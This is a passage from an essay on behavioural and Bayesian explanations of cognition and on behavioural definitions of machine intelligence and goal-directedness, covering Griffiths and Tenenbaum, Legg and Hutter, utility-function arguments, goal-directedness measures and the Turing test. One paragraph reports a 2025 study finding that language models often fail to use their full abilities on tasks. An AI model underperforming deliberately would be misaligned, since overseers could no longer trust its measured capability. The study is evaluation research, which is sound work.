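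This avoids the charge that beliefs are only a manner of speaking, but it has consequences that philosophers such as Jerry Fodor would not accept. Fodor held that beliefs are internal states that cause behaviour. For Dennett, two observers could attribute different beliefs to the same person, each making different mistakes in prediction, and there might be no further fact about which of them was right. His test also applies to very simple systems, such as a thermostat that "wants" the room at 20 degrees. This is one reason why theorists of artificial agents have tried to measure how much assuming a goal improves predictions of a machine's behaviour. A short description of data also does not settle what the data describe. A pattern in the combined answers of two hundred people might not be present in any one person's answers, as a dispute over some simple guesses showed.

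### Guessing the whole from a part

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked undergraduates to guess the total size or length of something from a single figure. For example, the students guessed how much a film would take altogether if it had taken $10 million so far, how long a poem was if a friend's favourite line was line 5, and how long an 18-year-old man would live. Other questions were about the length of pharaohs' reigns, films, careers in the US House of Representatives, cake baking times, and time spent on hold to a box office.

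The best guess depends on how such totals are distributed in the world, which statisticians call the *prior*. Write T for the total and t for the amount so far. Griffiths and Tenenbaum assumed that t was equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and T, which gives each possible t a probability density of 1/T. Bayes's rule multiplies this by the prior:

p(T | t) ∝ (1/T) · p(T), for T ≥ t

Film takings roughly follow a *power law*, in which most films earn little and a few earn enormous sums. The prior is then proportional to T^(−g), where a larger g means that big hits are rarer. Multiplying by 1/T gives T^(−(g+1)). For this to be a probability distribution, the area under it from t upwards must equal 1. The area is t^(−g)/g, and dividing by it gives

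p(T | t) = g · t^g / T^(g+1)

The chance that the total exceeds some figure m is the area above m, which comes to (t/m)^g. Griffiths and Tenenbaum took the best guess to be the median, the figure that the total is as likely to exceed as not. Setting (t/m)^g to one half and solving for m gives

m = 2^(1/g) · t

If g is 1, a film that has earned $40 million should reach $80 million. The power law that best fitted 5,302 real films had a g of about 1.7, so it predicted that the film would reach about 1.5 times its current earnings, or about $60 million.

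Other quantities need other rules. Life spans cluster around an average, which Griffiths and Tenenbaum put at about 75 years with a standard deviation of 16. The best guess for the life span of a man aged 18 or 39 is therefore about 75, and for a man aged 96 it is only slightly more than 96, whereas the film rule with g at 1 would give 192. For reigns and political careers, which follow an Erlang distribution, the best guess is the time so far plus a constant.

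Two groups of undergraduates took part, one of 208 and one of 142. Each student answered one question about each of five topics, and each question used one of five possible starting figures. After removing unusable answers, Griffiths and Tenenbaum had 126 to 197 answers per topic, or roughly 25 to 40 per starting figure. They also dropped a question about the length of marriages because 52% of the students said that marriages last forever.

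The students' median answers were indistinguishable from the model's best guesses for life spans, film running times, film takings, the lengths of poems and the lengths of political careers. In these five cases, none of the model's parameters were fitted to the students' answers, because the priors came from public records. The students also predicted cake baking times well, although these don't follow a simple curve.

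The students' answers about pharaohs' reigns had the right form but were too high. When Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked another 35 undergraduates for the length of a typical reign, the median reply was 30 years, roughly double the true figure. A prior based on that reply closely fitted the first group's answers. For a pharaoh who had ruled for 11 years, it gives a total of about 23 years, while the historical records give about 17 or 18. Because the new prior came from different people answering a different question, the students' overestimate of a typical reign is a reasonable explanation of the error.

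The waiting times are weaker evidence because nobody knew how they were distributed, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum chose the prior that best fitted the students' answers. Under that prior, someone who has already waited three minutes should expect to wait about four in total. The fit may reveal what the students assumed about queues, but it cannot show that their guesses were good. Explaining the guesses by this prior comes close to the circularity Skinner found in explaining drinking by thirst.

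### A crowd with two memories each

Each student had made only one guess per topic, so the neat curves came from combining the group's guesses. In a reply, Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) asked how little each student would need to know for the group to produce those curves. In their model, which later writers call MinK, a person recalls k cases, discards any that are too small to be relevant, and gives the smallest one left. If none is left, the person adds a fixed proportion to the figure in the question.

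Suppose someone can recall only two poems, one of 5 lines and one of 12, and is asked to predict a poem's total length from the line it has reached. At line 3 she says 5, and at line 7 she says 12. At line 20, both poems she remembers are too short, so she adds 30% and says 26. She doesn't know how the lengths of poems are distributed. But other people recall different poems, and if everyone's memories are random draws from real poems, the group's combined memories reflect that distribution even though no member knows it.

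Mozer and colleagues simulated as many people as had answered the original questions. When each simulated person had only two memories, the simulated groups' medians matched the students' about as well as the Bayesian model did, and better for several topics. The students' medians were at least as uncertain as the simulated ones, even though memories that sparse should make people's answers vary widely.

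The model did badly with the 96-year-old man. Hardly anyone in the simulation recalled a person who had lived longer, so most added 30% and predicted that he would die at nearly 125. Mozer and colleagues fixed this by cutting the addition to 3% for life spans, reasoning that people know roughly how long anyone can live. The change is sensible, but it gives the simulated people some knowledge of the distribution after all.

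Mozer and colleagues considered whether the two accounts were rivals. In Marr's terms, the Bayesian model might describe the problem, while their model described the procedure for solving it. They said they would have accepted this if their model had needed about twenty memories per person. But it needed only two, and they thought the difference between the accounts mattered because readers had taken the original study to show that individual minds contain detailed knowledge of the world's statistics.

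### Asking people about their own answers

Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, found a way to separate the two. They asked 35 people in Australia and Louisiana twenty questions on each of eight topics, with the topics mixed together. The first question on each topic used one of the original starting figures. The computer then picked each later figure at random between zero and the person's previous answer on that topic. For example, someone who predicted that a man would die at 80 might next be asked about a man of 52. If she then answered 76, the next question would be about a man aged between 0 and 76.

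Under this procedure, people who remember only two cases should end up repeating the same answer. For example, someone who recalls deaths at 70 and 89 answers 89 when asked about a man of 83. The next figure is below 89, and once a figure is 70 or lower, she answers 70. No later figure can exceed 70, so her answer never changes. In simulations where each person had two memories, at least 94% had reached this point after ten questions on most topics, and 77% had on film takings.

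If people choose their answers at random, giving each total as often as its probability warrants, rather than always giving the median, the Bayesian model instead predicts that a long chain of questions will settle into the prior, whatever the first figure was. When we draw a total from the prior, pick a figure at random below it, and then draw a new total consistent with that figure, the new totals also follow the prior over many repetitions. The person's later answers should therefore show what she believes about the distribution.

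On all six topics that Lewandowsky and colleagues analysed, people's last ten answers still tended to rise with the figure in the question, so they had not got stuck on one answer. For film takings, an extra $10 million in the question added about $8.6 million to the average answer, and only one of the 35 people showed no rise. The evidence was weaker for running times, where 16 people showed no rise, but the Bayesian model also predicts almost none. The answers on each topic quickly settled into roughly the real distribution for that topic. If tired people had been drifting towards an easy answer, the results for poems and pharaohs would have been similar, but they differed.

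Lewandowsky and colleagues compared the spread of people's answers with each model's predictions. The model that assumed two memories per person fit slightly better than the Bayesian model for poem lengths and life spans, but much worse for film takings and pharaohs' reigns. On average, its errors were nearly three times as large as the Bayesian model's.

This is strong evidence against the idea that people consult the same two memories every time. It also counts against any other rule that relies on a small, fixed set of cases, including one that averages them. But Lewandowsky and colleagues point out that a person might instead have a large store of cases and recall a few new ones for each question, favouring the smaller of those that are still possible. In this experiment, her answers would be indistinguishable from those of someone who knew the whole distribution and applied Bayes's rule.

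Lewandowsky and colleagues also accept that their data cannot separate what people believe about the totals from how they choose an answer. The two studies assumed different ways of choosing. A person who always said that a film would make one and a half times its takings so far would fit the original film results. In the repeated version, each question gives a new takings figure that is on average half her last answer, so her answers would shrink by an average of a quarter per question. They conclude only that "whatever people do is equivalent to use of the correct prior" together with random choice from the probabilities it implies.

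A prior that only summarises how answers depend on questions is what MacCorquodale and Meehl call an intervening variable. Claiming that the distribution is stored in someone's head makes it a hypothetical construct, and the good fit does not support that extra claim. The original fit also did not show that individuals had the knowledge that the group had. It did establish which answers needed explaining and why they were good. Mozer and colleagues could add a mechanism only because their simple rule approximated the right solution, and it took another behavioural experiment to rule that mechanism out.

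### Whether this repeats behaviourism's mistake

By then, psychologists were applying Bayesian models to much of human thought. Tenenbaum and colleagues (2006) said that their models of how people generalise from a few examples described what inference achieves, not the psychological processes behind it. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, Jones and Love (2011) criticised much of this research for trying to explain behaviour from rational principles alone, setting mechanism aside as behaviourism had.

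The comparison is inexact because Skinner wanted to remove beliefs and goals from explanations, while a Bayesian model needs both to make any prediction. But Jones and Love were concerned with what both approaches ignore. A modeller who considers only final answers discards evidence about process, such as how long people take or what they attend to, which could show that a model with a perfect fit is wrong. They also complained that modellers seldom measured the environment they assumed or compared several Bayesian models of the same task. Bayes's rule is simple, so much of a model's success may come from the hypotheses its author chose to include. Jones and Love wanted modellers to say which of those choices were claims about the mind and which were only there to make the calculation work.

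The everyday-prediction study avoids some of these problems but not others. Griffiths and Tenenbaum measured the environment using data on thousands of films and a complete table of life spans. They couldn't do this for waiting times, so the model could hardly fail to match people's predictions there. They also assumed that people report the median, which is a claim about how people choose an answer, and the later experiment needed a different assumption.

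In *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman, Griffiths, Tenenbaum and two colleagues replied that Jones and Love's criticism would be right if anyone held the position it attacked. They said that Bayesian researchers care a great deal about algorithms, representations and, eventually, neural circuits. They added that these researchers also study the structure of the environment when data are available, and compare rival models both within and between papers. In their view, the field already did what Jones and Love recommended. *Enlightenment grows from fundamentals* (2011), another commentary, accepted the need to combine the two kinds of analysis but argued that work on processes depends on first having the more abstract account.

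By 2011 both sides had some merit. Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish had tested a rival mechanism and linked the Bayesian answer to a possible use of memory, which is what Jones and Love were asking for, but they did so after critics had proposed the rival. Analysing the problem people face is enough to explain why their guesses are good, but the claim that they make Bayesian calculations is about process and needs the evidence that Jones and Love had in mind.

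### Adding the cost of thinking

*Resource-rational analysis* gives the inner environment a larger part. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set it out most fully in 2020. A theorist begins with the problem, as in Anderson's method, and then proposes a set of procedures that a mind could plausibly carry out, with the time or effort each one takes. She predicts that people will use the procedure a for which

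expected benefit of a − expected cost of a

is greatest. The best answer to the original problem may cost too much to find, in which case a cruder procedure is the rational choice.

In 2014 Edward Vul and colleagues argued that acting on very few samples can be the best policy when samples take time. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two bets, one of which wins each time, and all her experience together would show that the left one has a 70% chance of winning. She can recall only individual cases, each of which has a 70% chance of favouring the left bet. If she recalls one case and follows it, she has a 58% chance of picking the winner (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If she recalls three and follows the majority, her chance rises only to about 61%. If each bet takes 20 seconds to place and each memory takes one second to recall, in an hour she picks about 99 winners with one memory per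 bet, 96 with three, and 90 by guessing. If placing a bet takes a minute, three memories do slightly better than one.

An ordinary rational analysis would treat the gap between her 58% and the 70% she could have achieved as an error. Resource-rational analysis explains the gap, and predicts that it will shrink when mistakes have worse consequences or thinking takes less effort. Lieder and his colleagues tested this kind of prediction in 2018 by studying anchoring, people's tendency to stay too close to the first number they consider. If people start from that number and adjust it step by step, they should stop sooner when time is penalised and continue for longer when errors are. As predicted, participants were more biased in the first case and less biased in the second.

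These predictions require assumptions about the inside of the system. "Recall one case" and "adjust step by step" describe operations, and a different list of operations would make a different procedure optimal. A theorist who chose the operations and their penalties after seeing the results could make almost any blunder look rational. The anchoring experiment reduces this risk because the experimenters set the penalties for time and error themselves, but they still had to assume that people adjust in steps.

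## Definitions of artificial agents by what they do

A psychologist who explains behaviour from goals and surroundings has to guess both, but someone defining intelligence for machines can specify them in the definition. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines an agent's intelligence as its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gives a formula for it.

In their scheme, an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history of actions, observations and rewards. The rewards define the goal, so an environment that consists of chess pays the agent for winning. The agent is simply a policy, π. V(π, μ) is the total reward that policy π can expect in environment μ, and Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which this total can never exceed 1. An agent's score is

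Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum covers every such environment that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. For example, a string of a trillion zeros has a small K because a short loop can print it, while a long string of coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself.

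Suppose there are only two environments. One pays for alternating between two buttons and has a shortest program of 2 bits. The other is chess, at 5 bits. (Real programs would be much longer.) A simple learner expects a reward of 0.8 from the buttons and 0.2 from chess, while a chess machine expects 0.2 and 1. Their scores are:

- learner: (1/4 × 0.8) + (1/32 × 0.2) ≈ 0.206
- chess machine: (1/4 × 0.2) + (1/32 × 1) ≈ 0.081

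Legg and Hutter rank real programs in the same way. They put Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a program that only keeps a table of which action has brought the best rewards after each observation, because the table is of some use in almost every environment.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight in their measure of intelligence because they think intelligent agents should prefer simple hypotheses. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but it gives 58 next. An agent that favours simple patterns will do well on average in a test weighted towards simple environments.

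The formula also favours foresight, although it has no term for it. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at a playground slide can rest for a tiny reward, or climb for no reward and then collect a larger one on the way down. Over two turns, climbing yields about five times as much reward as resting, so an agent that looks only one turn ahead collects less. The score counts only rewards, though an observer might say that the better agent plans. Two agents with the same policy always score the same, and Legg and Hutter accept that a gigantic table of stored answers could score very highly.

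Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a computer can only approach the true value in the limit, which makes the definition hard to turn into a practical test.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Theorists fix the language by choosing a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. Legg and Hutter thought the choice mattered little. One such machine can imitate another using a translating program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that translator to any K. They expected the translator to be short for reasonable machines.

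But K is in the exponent, so a change of only three bits changes a weight by a factor of eight. If a different machine describes chess in 2 bits and the button game in 5, chess gets eight times its earlier weight and the button game an eighth. The learner in the toy case then scores 0.075 and the chess machine 0.256, which reverses their order.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that some choice of reference machine gives any computable agent a score near the minimum. The same is true of AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when it and the test use the same machine. If AIXI's first action is to press the left button, for example, a reference machine can put 99% of the total weight on an environment that never rewards an agent that starts with the left button, and gives the maximum reward forever to one that starts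 with anything else. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. A machine can also put most of the weight on an environment that punishes every departure from some chosen policy. That policy then scores almost as well as any policy could, even if it consists of doing nothing.

Allowing only natural machines, perhaps those that need just a short translator to and from an ordinary one, would not exclude all the rigged machines. One rigged machine makes AIXI keep to a fixed policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than 1% of the maximum reward. Leike and Hutter's bounds imply that this machine needs only about seven extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. The translator in the other direction is also fairly short if the policy is simple, such as doing nothing. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out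 that the requirement still leaves open the choice of which machine counts as ordinary.

This shows that someone has to decide which environments matter, but not that a definition of intelligence needs to mention mechanism. Anderson made much the same kind of decision when he used newspaper headlines to represent the environment of human memory. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) comes close to this position, accepting performance across many environments as a guide to intelligence but rejecting the appeal to simplicity. An engineer comparing delivery robots could weight streets by how often the robots will use them, which would give definite scores but not universal ones.

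### Skill, knowledge and experience

Suppose two programs play chess identically, but one learned from fifty games and the other from fifty million. They have the same policy from now on, so they get the same universal intelligence score, even though most people would call the first a much better learner.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objected to defining intelligence by skill, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill at a task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it was not prepared for, and he designed the ARC-AGI puzzles with this definition in mind. To judge a performance by his standard, a tester has to know what the system started with and how much practice it has had.

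Legg and Hutter wrote that dealing with a difficult problem immediately is a sign of experience, and that intelligence is more like the ability to adapt quickly. The agent they score isn't told which environment it is in, so it usually has to learn something to do well. But their score cannot distinguish an agent that works out what to do from one whose builder worked it out beforehand. Leike and Hutter showed that a table listing an agent's move after every possible history, up to some number of moves, can match that agent's score arbitrarily closely if the table covers enough moves and later rewards count for less. If each reward counts for 5% less than the one before, a table covering the first 100 moves comes within 0.006 of the agent's score.

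Chollet's objection is serious for definitions based on present behaviour, but less so for behavioural theories in Skinner's sense, which include the learner's history. A tester who trains two agents from scratch can record how much practice each one needs without looking inside either. Built-in knowledge is harder to account for. A newborn animal or an untrained program may already have a great deal, and the tester can only estimate how much from its design, its evolutionary history or its behaviour before practice.

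### Whether having a goal is a matter of behaviour

AI safety researchers often want to know whether a system is *goal-directed*, meaning roughly that it pursues some outcome and adapts when something gets in its way. The researcher Rohin Shah asked whether very capable systems must be goal-directed, and whether less goal-directed systems would be safer.

Adam Shimi argued that goal-directedness must be a property of behaviour. Researchers want to use the concept to predict how safe a system is and how well it competes with other systems, and both depend only on what the system does. If goal-directedness depended on internal structure, two systems that behaved identically could differ in goal-directedness while being equally safe and competitive, so the difference would be irrelevant to what researchers want to predict.

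Richard Ngo answered with the example of anger. Knowing that someone is angry helps others predict whether he will hit them, but two equally angry people may not be equally dangerous, because one may be tired and go to bed. People can also fantasise about violence without committing it, or pretend to be angry. Ngo thought a behavioural definition of anger would not capture these cases, and expected a behavioural definition of goal-directedness to have the same problem.

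Shimi conceded that his argument about the two systems probably failed, but he kept the conclusion. If a person pretending to be angry would act exactly like an angry person in every possible situation, the pretence makes no difference to whether he will throw a punch. Shimi agreed that nobody could ever have a complete record of how a system would behave, and that studying its internals is the only practical way to predict its behaviour in situations nobody has observed. He held only that internals are evidence about goal-directedness and do not constitute it.

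Shimi's reply is right about prediction, but only because a complete record of what someone would do in every situation already contains all the predictions. It doesn't follow that behaviour must define goal-directedness. As another critic pointed out, goal-directedness may be a cause of behaviour, and a cause can have features its effects lack. Doctors don't define infection as coughing, for example, even though whether a patient spreads an infection depends on what he coughs out.

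Ngo also gave an example from Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo searches through possible future moves before it plays. One of its components, a network that evaluates positions, can play well without any search. An observer would have trouble telling the two apart from their games, but knowing which one is playing helps her predict how it will handle a position she has never seen.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* proposes a structural definition alongside the behavioural one. An agent is mechanistically goal-directed to the extent that an investigator can separate its workings into a compact representation of a goal and a process that pursues it. The distinction is like that between people who tend to tell the truth and people who value telling it. Similarly, two programs might both get through a maze, one by systematic search and the other by good rules of thumb.

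Shimi replied that the two maze programs would behave differently, because the rules of thumb would fail in some untried maze. That is probably true of most such pairs, though not of calculators A and B. The structural definition can also be tested in its own way, because if the goal is separate from the process that pursues it, an engineer should be able to redirect the agent by altering only the goal, without making the agent less capable.

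### A utility function for every policy

A behavioural definition might count an agent as goal-directed if it maximises a *utility function*, a rule that assigns each possible outcome a number for how much the agent is supposed to want it. Shah objected that every policy maximises some utility function if the function can assign numbers to whole histories.

To prove it, take any policy π that always chooses a definite action. For every complete history h, let

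U(h) = 1 if each action in h is the one π would choose at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π produces a history with utility 1, whatever the environment does. No policy can do better than 1, so π is optimal for U. The same argument works if π sometimes chooses at random, provided U(h) is 1 whenever π gives each action in h a nonzero probability.

One of Shah's examples was a robot that only twitches, which perfectly maximises a function that gives 1 to histories full of the right twitches. Leike and Hutter used a similar construction to show that no policy beats another across all computable environments. They take a policy and a supposed improvement on it, find a point where the two act differently, and describe an environment that always rewards the first policy from then on and never rewards the second.

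Any policy maximises some utility function, because a function can always be written that restates the policy. Saying that an agent maximises some utility function therefore rules out no behaviour. The same freedom in choosing a function makes it harder to infer an agent's rewards from its policy. This does not show that nothing has goals, because the proof depends on allowing functions that only restate the policy. If a theorist may assign utility only to where a mouse ends up, and not to how it moved, she can say that a mouse wandering at random is poor at maximising a utility function that rewards reaching the cheese.

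A simple utility function can also fail to explain behaviour. If it assigns every outcome the same value, every policy is optimal, including a random one. A useful restriction therefore has to exclude functions that only restate the policy and functions that rank no outcome above another.

### Measuring directedness towards a stated goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a way to quantify Dennett's intentional stance. It measures how much better an observer can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming that the agent pursues a stated goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

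Their method compares the real agent with a family of imaginary ones. Each imaginary agent chooses better actions more often than worse ones, to a degree set by a number β. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β rises it comes closer to always choosing the best action. For a single decision with n possible actions, the measure is

G = max over β of the average of [log₂ π_β(a) − log₂(1/n)]

Here a is the action the real agent takes, and π_β(a) is the probability that the imaginary agent would take it in the same circumstances. The average is over the real agent's behaviour.

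Suppose a mouse stands at a junction, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can smell which side it is on. If the mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time, the best-fitting imaginary mouse does too, and G is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 1, or about 0.53 bits. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and a mouse that turns at random scores 0.

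A mouse that always turns left also scores 0 for the goal of reaching the cheese. It is perfectly predictable and finds the cheese half the time, but assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help predict where it turns. It scores 1 bit for the goal of reaching the left arm. If the observer could use Shah's function as the goal, any mouse with fixed habits would score the full 1 bit. A high score is therefore informative only if the observer names the goal in advance or chooses it from a limited list.

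An agent may score low because it isn't pursuing the goal or because it can't reach it. Everitt and colleagues tried to separate these causes in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They measured a model's abilities on the parts of a task, calculated how well it would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and compared this with its actual performance. If a model's abilities should let it complete 80 tasks out of 100 and it completes 50, lack of ability doesn't explain the shortfall of 30.

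Most of the tested models did not make full use of their abilities, and prompts urging them to try harder made only a moderate difference. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not hold for current ones. The method also assumes that a model's ability to do a whole task follows from its ability to do the parts. If combining the parts takes another skill that was not measured, a model that lacks it will look unmotivated.

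### Whether the measurement is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures how well a system fits a chosen model of goals and decisions, not a property of the system itself.

Some of their examples concern goals that the agent cannot affect. If there is no cheese in the maze, or a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, wandering at random is as good as any plan. They acknowledge that the 2024 measure gives zero in the empty maze, but object that every other behaviour there would also get zero. Zero seems right, because nothing a mouse does in an empty maze shows whether it wants cheese. But this means the score depends on the maze as well as the mouse, so even a mouse that loves cheese scores zero in a maze without any.

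Their point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would cheese tomorrow do? An experimenter can settle some of these questions by swapping the cheese for another kind or feeding the mouse first. MacCorquodale proposed a similar way to find out what made someone say "Dutch". But the experimenter can always add another condition to the description of the goal, so no finite set of experiments will test them all.

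Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice after the same cheese. If one sees the other walk away from the cheese, she has to judge whether her rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the rival may be judging her in the same way. The calculations needed to model this grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a good reason to distrust scores from single-agent models when several agents interact. It doesn't make the scores subjective, since many objective quantities take too much computation to calculate.

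They argue that looking inside a system does not avoid the difficulty, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different means, and part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse, for example, might find cheese by looking for something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, but this is weak evidence. Sorting points into two groups is barely a goal, and the networks had learned their tasks. If the tasks call for different answers, running a network would show which one it had learned, so its weights must contain that information in a form the classifier failed to detect.

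Their argument does establish that goal-directedness is relative to a stated goal and a model of the environment. Two researchers who choose the same utility function and model should agree on a mouse's score, just as two physicists who choose the same frame of reference will agree on an object's speed. The comparison fails when nobody knows the goal. Physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, but a researcher looking for an AI system's hidden goal has to start from a list of candidates. If the true goal isn't on the list, she may find nothing, or settle on a goal that fits only the situations she has tested.

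Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to observe how agents behave in realistic simulations with other agents, without first attributing goals to them. This approach relies on behaviour at least as much as the measure they criticise. They accept that existing measures can be useful in suitable settings, and that simulations may become outdated as people find new uses for AI.

### Counting outputs against size

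*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* leaves out goals and rewards and compares what a system can produce with how much it takes to describe the system. Its *intelligence density* is

I(S) = log₂ N(S) / C(S)

N(S) is the number of independent outputs that system S can give to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one hardly shortens the description of the other. C(S) is the length in bits of a full description of the system, including its program and stored data.

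For example, a table of the 100 products of single-digit numbers takes about 700 bits, so its density is log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01. A table of 10,000 products at the same 7 bits each takes 70,000 bits, for a density of about 0.0002 (the paper's figure of 0.00005 doesn't follow from its other numbers). The method of long multiplication takes perhaps 800 bits, including the small table, and works for numbers of any length. Its density for two n-digit numbers is about 6.6n/800, which is 0.017 for two-digit numbers and 0.83 for hundred-digit numbers.

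On this definition, a system *knows* a subject if the number of outputs it can produce keeps growing as the problems get larger, while its description stays the same length. A table only memorises, because it needs a new entry for every answer. An adding circuit built for a fixed number of digits computes sums but doesn't know addition, because longer numbers need a larger circuit. The same would be true of an ordinary pocket calculator. A person who can add single digits and carry does know addition, as long as the paper she works on doesn't count as part of her.

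The definition does not depend on whether a system's answers are correct, which is a separate question about the subject matter. A system that produced endless independent wrong answers would have the same density as one that got them all right.

Outputs alone therefore don't determine the score, because C depends on what is inside the system. A table and a procedure can give the same answers to every problem in a finite range and still have very different densities. But the same paper proposes that an interrogator can detect knowledge from outside by setting a problem too large for any plausible table, such as multiplying two 100-digit numbers, and checking whether the system gets from each step to the next by a short, regular rule.

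If the system passes, she has good reason to rule out a lookup table, since one covering all such problems would need about 10^200 entries. She infers this from the machine's limited storage as well as its answers. She still can't tell how large C is, or whether the system would work with a thousand digits.

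## Whether intelligent behaviour is enough to be intelligent

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, and proposed replacing it with a game. In the version that became standard, a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, then says which is the person. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. He treated success in the game as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, since a machine might think in a way that lets the judge identify it.

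In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a preregistered five-minute Turing test on two separate groups of people. Each judge talked at the same time to another participant and to one of four systems, then decided which was human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, judges chose it as the human 73% of the time. Meta's LLaMa-3.1, given the same instructions, was chosen 56% of the time, which did not differ significantly from the 50% expected by chance.

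The two baseline systems did much worse, with GPT-4o scoring 21% and ELIZA, a 1960s program that picks out key words and turns them into questions, scoring 23%. GPT-4o can do much that ELIZA can't, so these scores don't rank systems by intelligence. GPT-4.5's result shows it could sound more human than a human stranger for five minutes, which is a narrower achievement than Turing's question suggests.

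### Inferring intelligence as people do with one another

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) makes a broader argument from behaviour and answers yes for current language models. It uses a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks humans can do. The paper takes this to require both breadth, meaning ability in areas such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. A pocket calculator is not generally intelligent because it lacks breadth, however good it is at arithmetic.

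Their case rests on a comparison with how people judge one another. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they point out that nobody looks inside other people's heads to check that they understand. Instead, "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", and they see no reason to treat machines differently. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, describes the three tiers of evidence they use:

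- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level: gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues hold that the leading models have reached the first two. They don't require the third because hardly any people reach it. They also don't require perfection, mastery of every field or a humanlike design.

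They answer most objections about what models lack by pointing to an intelligent being, real or imagined, that lacks the same thing. They compare models making things up to people having false memories. On the lack of a body, they argue that people would credit an alien with intelligence even if they knew it only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking did his work almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Their example of intelligence that doesn't set its own goals is the oracle at Delphi, imagined as something that gives true answers only when asked.

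Some of these answers are better than others. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, pointed out that Chen and colleagues call it anthropocentric to require a body, although their definition refers to what humans can do, some of which involves moving about. Chen and colleagues answer the complaint that models need far more data than children by saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach her level plays as well as one who took a single year. That is true of their chess, but François Chollet's definition, described in the previous section, measures intelligence by the speed of learning, so someone who accepts it will think the reply doesn't address the complaint.

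Critics say that language models contain no representation of their physical surroundings. Chen and colleagues reply that having a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. On this view, whether a system has a world model depends on which questions it can answer rather than on what is inside it. A system with every answer stored in advance would therefore qualify, and Block's best-known argument, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), is based on such a system.

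### Repairing the definition before attacking it

Ned Block wanted to refute the idea that intelligence is a matter of behaviour, so he first constructed the strongest version of it he could. The crudest version defines intelligence as passing Turing's test. That makes the test infallible, so a machine that failed because of a blown fuse could not be intelligent. Defining intelligence as a disposition to pass is better, because a system can have the disposition and still fail on a particular occasion.

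This still depends on judges, who may reject an intelligent machine for its mechanical style or accept a stupid one. Block's example of the second error was Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted him to leave the room while she talked to it. Block therefore removed the judge. He granted, for the sake of argument, that somebody could define a "sensible" reply without mentioning intelligence. Intelligence then becomes a disposition to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type.

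Philosophers had three stock objections to definitions of this kind. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach had pointed out that a person's behaviour depends on all his beliefs and desires together. Someone who wants an ice cream won't take the cone if he thinks it is full of axle grease. Hilary Putnam had imagined perfect actors, who feel pain without ever showing it or act as if they are in pain when they feel none. And a paralysed person can be in pain while unable to do anything about it.

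An intelligent being may not act intelligently, because it wants to seem stupid or is unable to move. Block dealt with such cases by replacing "disposition" with "capacity" in the behavioural definition of intelligence. A chess champion who loses to her young nephew on purpose still has the capacity to beat him, and a paralysed person may have the capacity to answer questions but no means of using it. The reverse case, a being without intelligence that pretends perfectly to have it, seems impossible, because keeping up the pretence would take intelligence.

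The final definition, which avoids all three objections, is that intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, is "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any sequence of remarks.

### The machine that looks up its conversations

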